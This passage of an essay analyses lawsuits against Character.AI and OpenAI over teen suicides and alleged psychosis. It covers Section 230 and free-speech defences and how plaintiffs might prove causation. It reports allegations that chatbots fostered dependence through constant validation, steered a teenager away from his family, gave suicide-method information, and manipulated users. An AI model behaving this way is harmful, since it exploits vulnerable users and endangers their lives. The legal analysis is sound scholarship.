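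In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, so those claims could fall under the strict rules on defective products, which don't normally apply to ideas or services. She also let Garcia continue to sue Google, which had close ties to Character.AI. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused a death.

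Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent through its memory, imitation of human empathy and constant validation, discouraged him from turning to his family, and gave him information about suicide methods. In an amended complaint, they alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on self-harm in the year before Adam died so that ChatGPT would keep conversations about self-harm going.

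OpenAI denies causing Adam's death. It answered that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. Like the tobacco companies' old defence, the last argument puts the responsibility on the user. It seems weaker against a 16-year-old, particularly if the company knew that teenagers were using the product.

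In October 2026 the legal organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners filed more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. In the others, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Tech Justice Law (2026) alleges that design defects let ChatGPT exploit people's vulnerabilities and make them dependent. It expects the cases to join a group that Californian courts are handling together.

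The Habib case shows that addiction is not essential to this kind of claim. Habib's father describes "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months", which doesn't sound like compulsive use. The central allegation is that the chatbot persuaded Habib that life was suffering. If that is true, the content of the conversations mattered more than their length.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provides. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can usually sue the user but not the platform.

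Social media companies have also used Section 230 to defend their designs. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing many of the cases, ruled on the disputed features individually. She held that the law blocked product claims over endless feeds and the lack of default limits on session length, because changing those features would affect how a platform publishes its users' posts. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and obstacles to deleting an account. The time limits in Meta's settlement therefore do not show that a court could have ordered them in a product case.

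Section 230 fits chatbots less well because they write their own answers. A company can argue that the answers draw on other people's text and respond to the user's prompt, but neither the user nor an author in the training data wrote them. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked at a 2023 hearing that AI-generated material might not be protected, but this was not a ruling. OpenAI has invoked Section 230 against the Raines. Stan reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots, but Character.AI sought dismissal of Garcia's case on free speech grounds, so that case is not an example.

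Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects what its characters say and the public's right to hear it. Courts have generally refused to hold musicians and game makers liable when someone who enjoyed their work died or became violent. Judge Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a language model's output was speech. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed her decision. Another judge could reasonably disagree, since people can clearly receive information and ideas from a chatbot.

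Section 230 and the First Amendment are weaker defences in a deception case. Section 230 doesn't cover OpenAI's own statements, such as telling parents that ChatGPT is safe, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. This helps explain why the states focus their suits on OpenAI's safety claims.

### Could a plaintiff prove that a chatbot caused the harm?

Someone who sues over a chatbot has to prove the same two kinds of causation as Martinez but faces different difficulties. Judge Perez accepted that Martinez's amended complaint might plausibly show that ultra-processed food can raise the risk of disease, but he lost on whether particular products had made him ill. A person who used one company's chatbot would not have to divide the blame among 179 products. It may be harder to show that chatbots can cause dependence at all, because the longest randomised trials lasted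 about a month and found only small changes in attachment.

Conversation logs supply much of the evidence that the food case lacked. Martinez had to reconstruct twelve years of meals, while a chatbot's logs can show what it wrote, when, and how the user replied. They may show that a user first mentioned a delusion after the chatbot suggested it, or that a chatbot kept talking after a child tried to leave. But users can delete conversations, and families may need a court order to get records that only the company holds.

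The logs can also help the company. The Raines' lawyers counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT in Adam's conversations and said that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. But OpenAI used the same conversations to report that ChatGPT had suggested he seek help more than 100 times. Logs also leave out most of what happened at home and at school, and they can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

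A plaintiff alleging defective design must also connect the harm to the design. This is easier to test with software than with food, because an expert could replay a conversation. Suppose the original version gives a dangerous reply in 30 of 100 attempts, and a version trained without user ratings does so in 3. The original is then ten times as likely to give that reply, and by the formula used for smokers, there is a 90% chance that the design was responsible for it. The test would be possible only if the company had kept the old model, its instructions and the user's saved memories, and it would not prove that the reply caused the injury.

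For a claim about compulsive use, the company's A/B tests could be more useful than the logs, because they compare similar groups of users given different versions. In the invented launch test described earlier, 12% of users regretted their use with one version and 19% with the other. If a user of the second version regretted their use, the chance that the change caused the regret would be (19 − 12)/19, or 37%, which is too low to win on statistics alone. Among the hypothetical susceptible users, whose regret rose from 12% to 50%, the chance would be 76%. It would therefore help a plaintiff to show that they belonged to that group, and their logs might be the best evidence.
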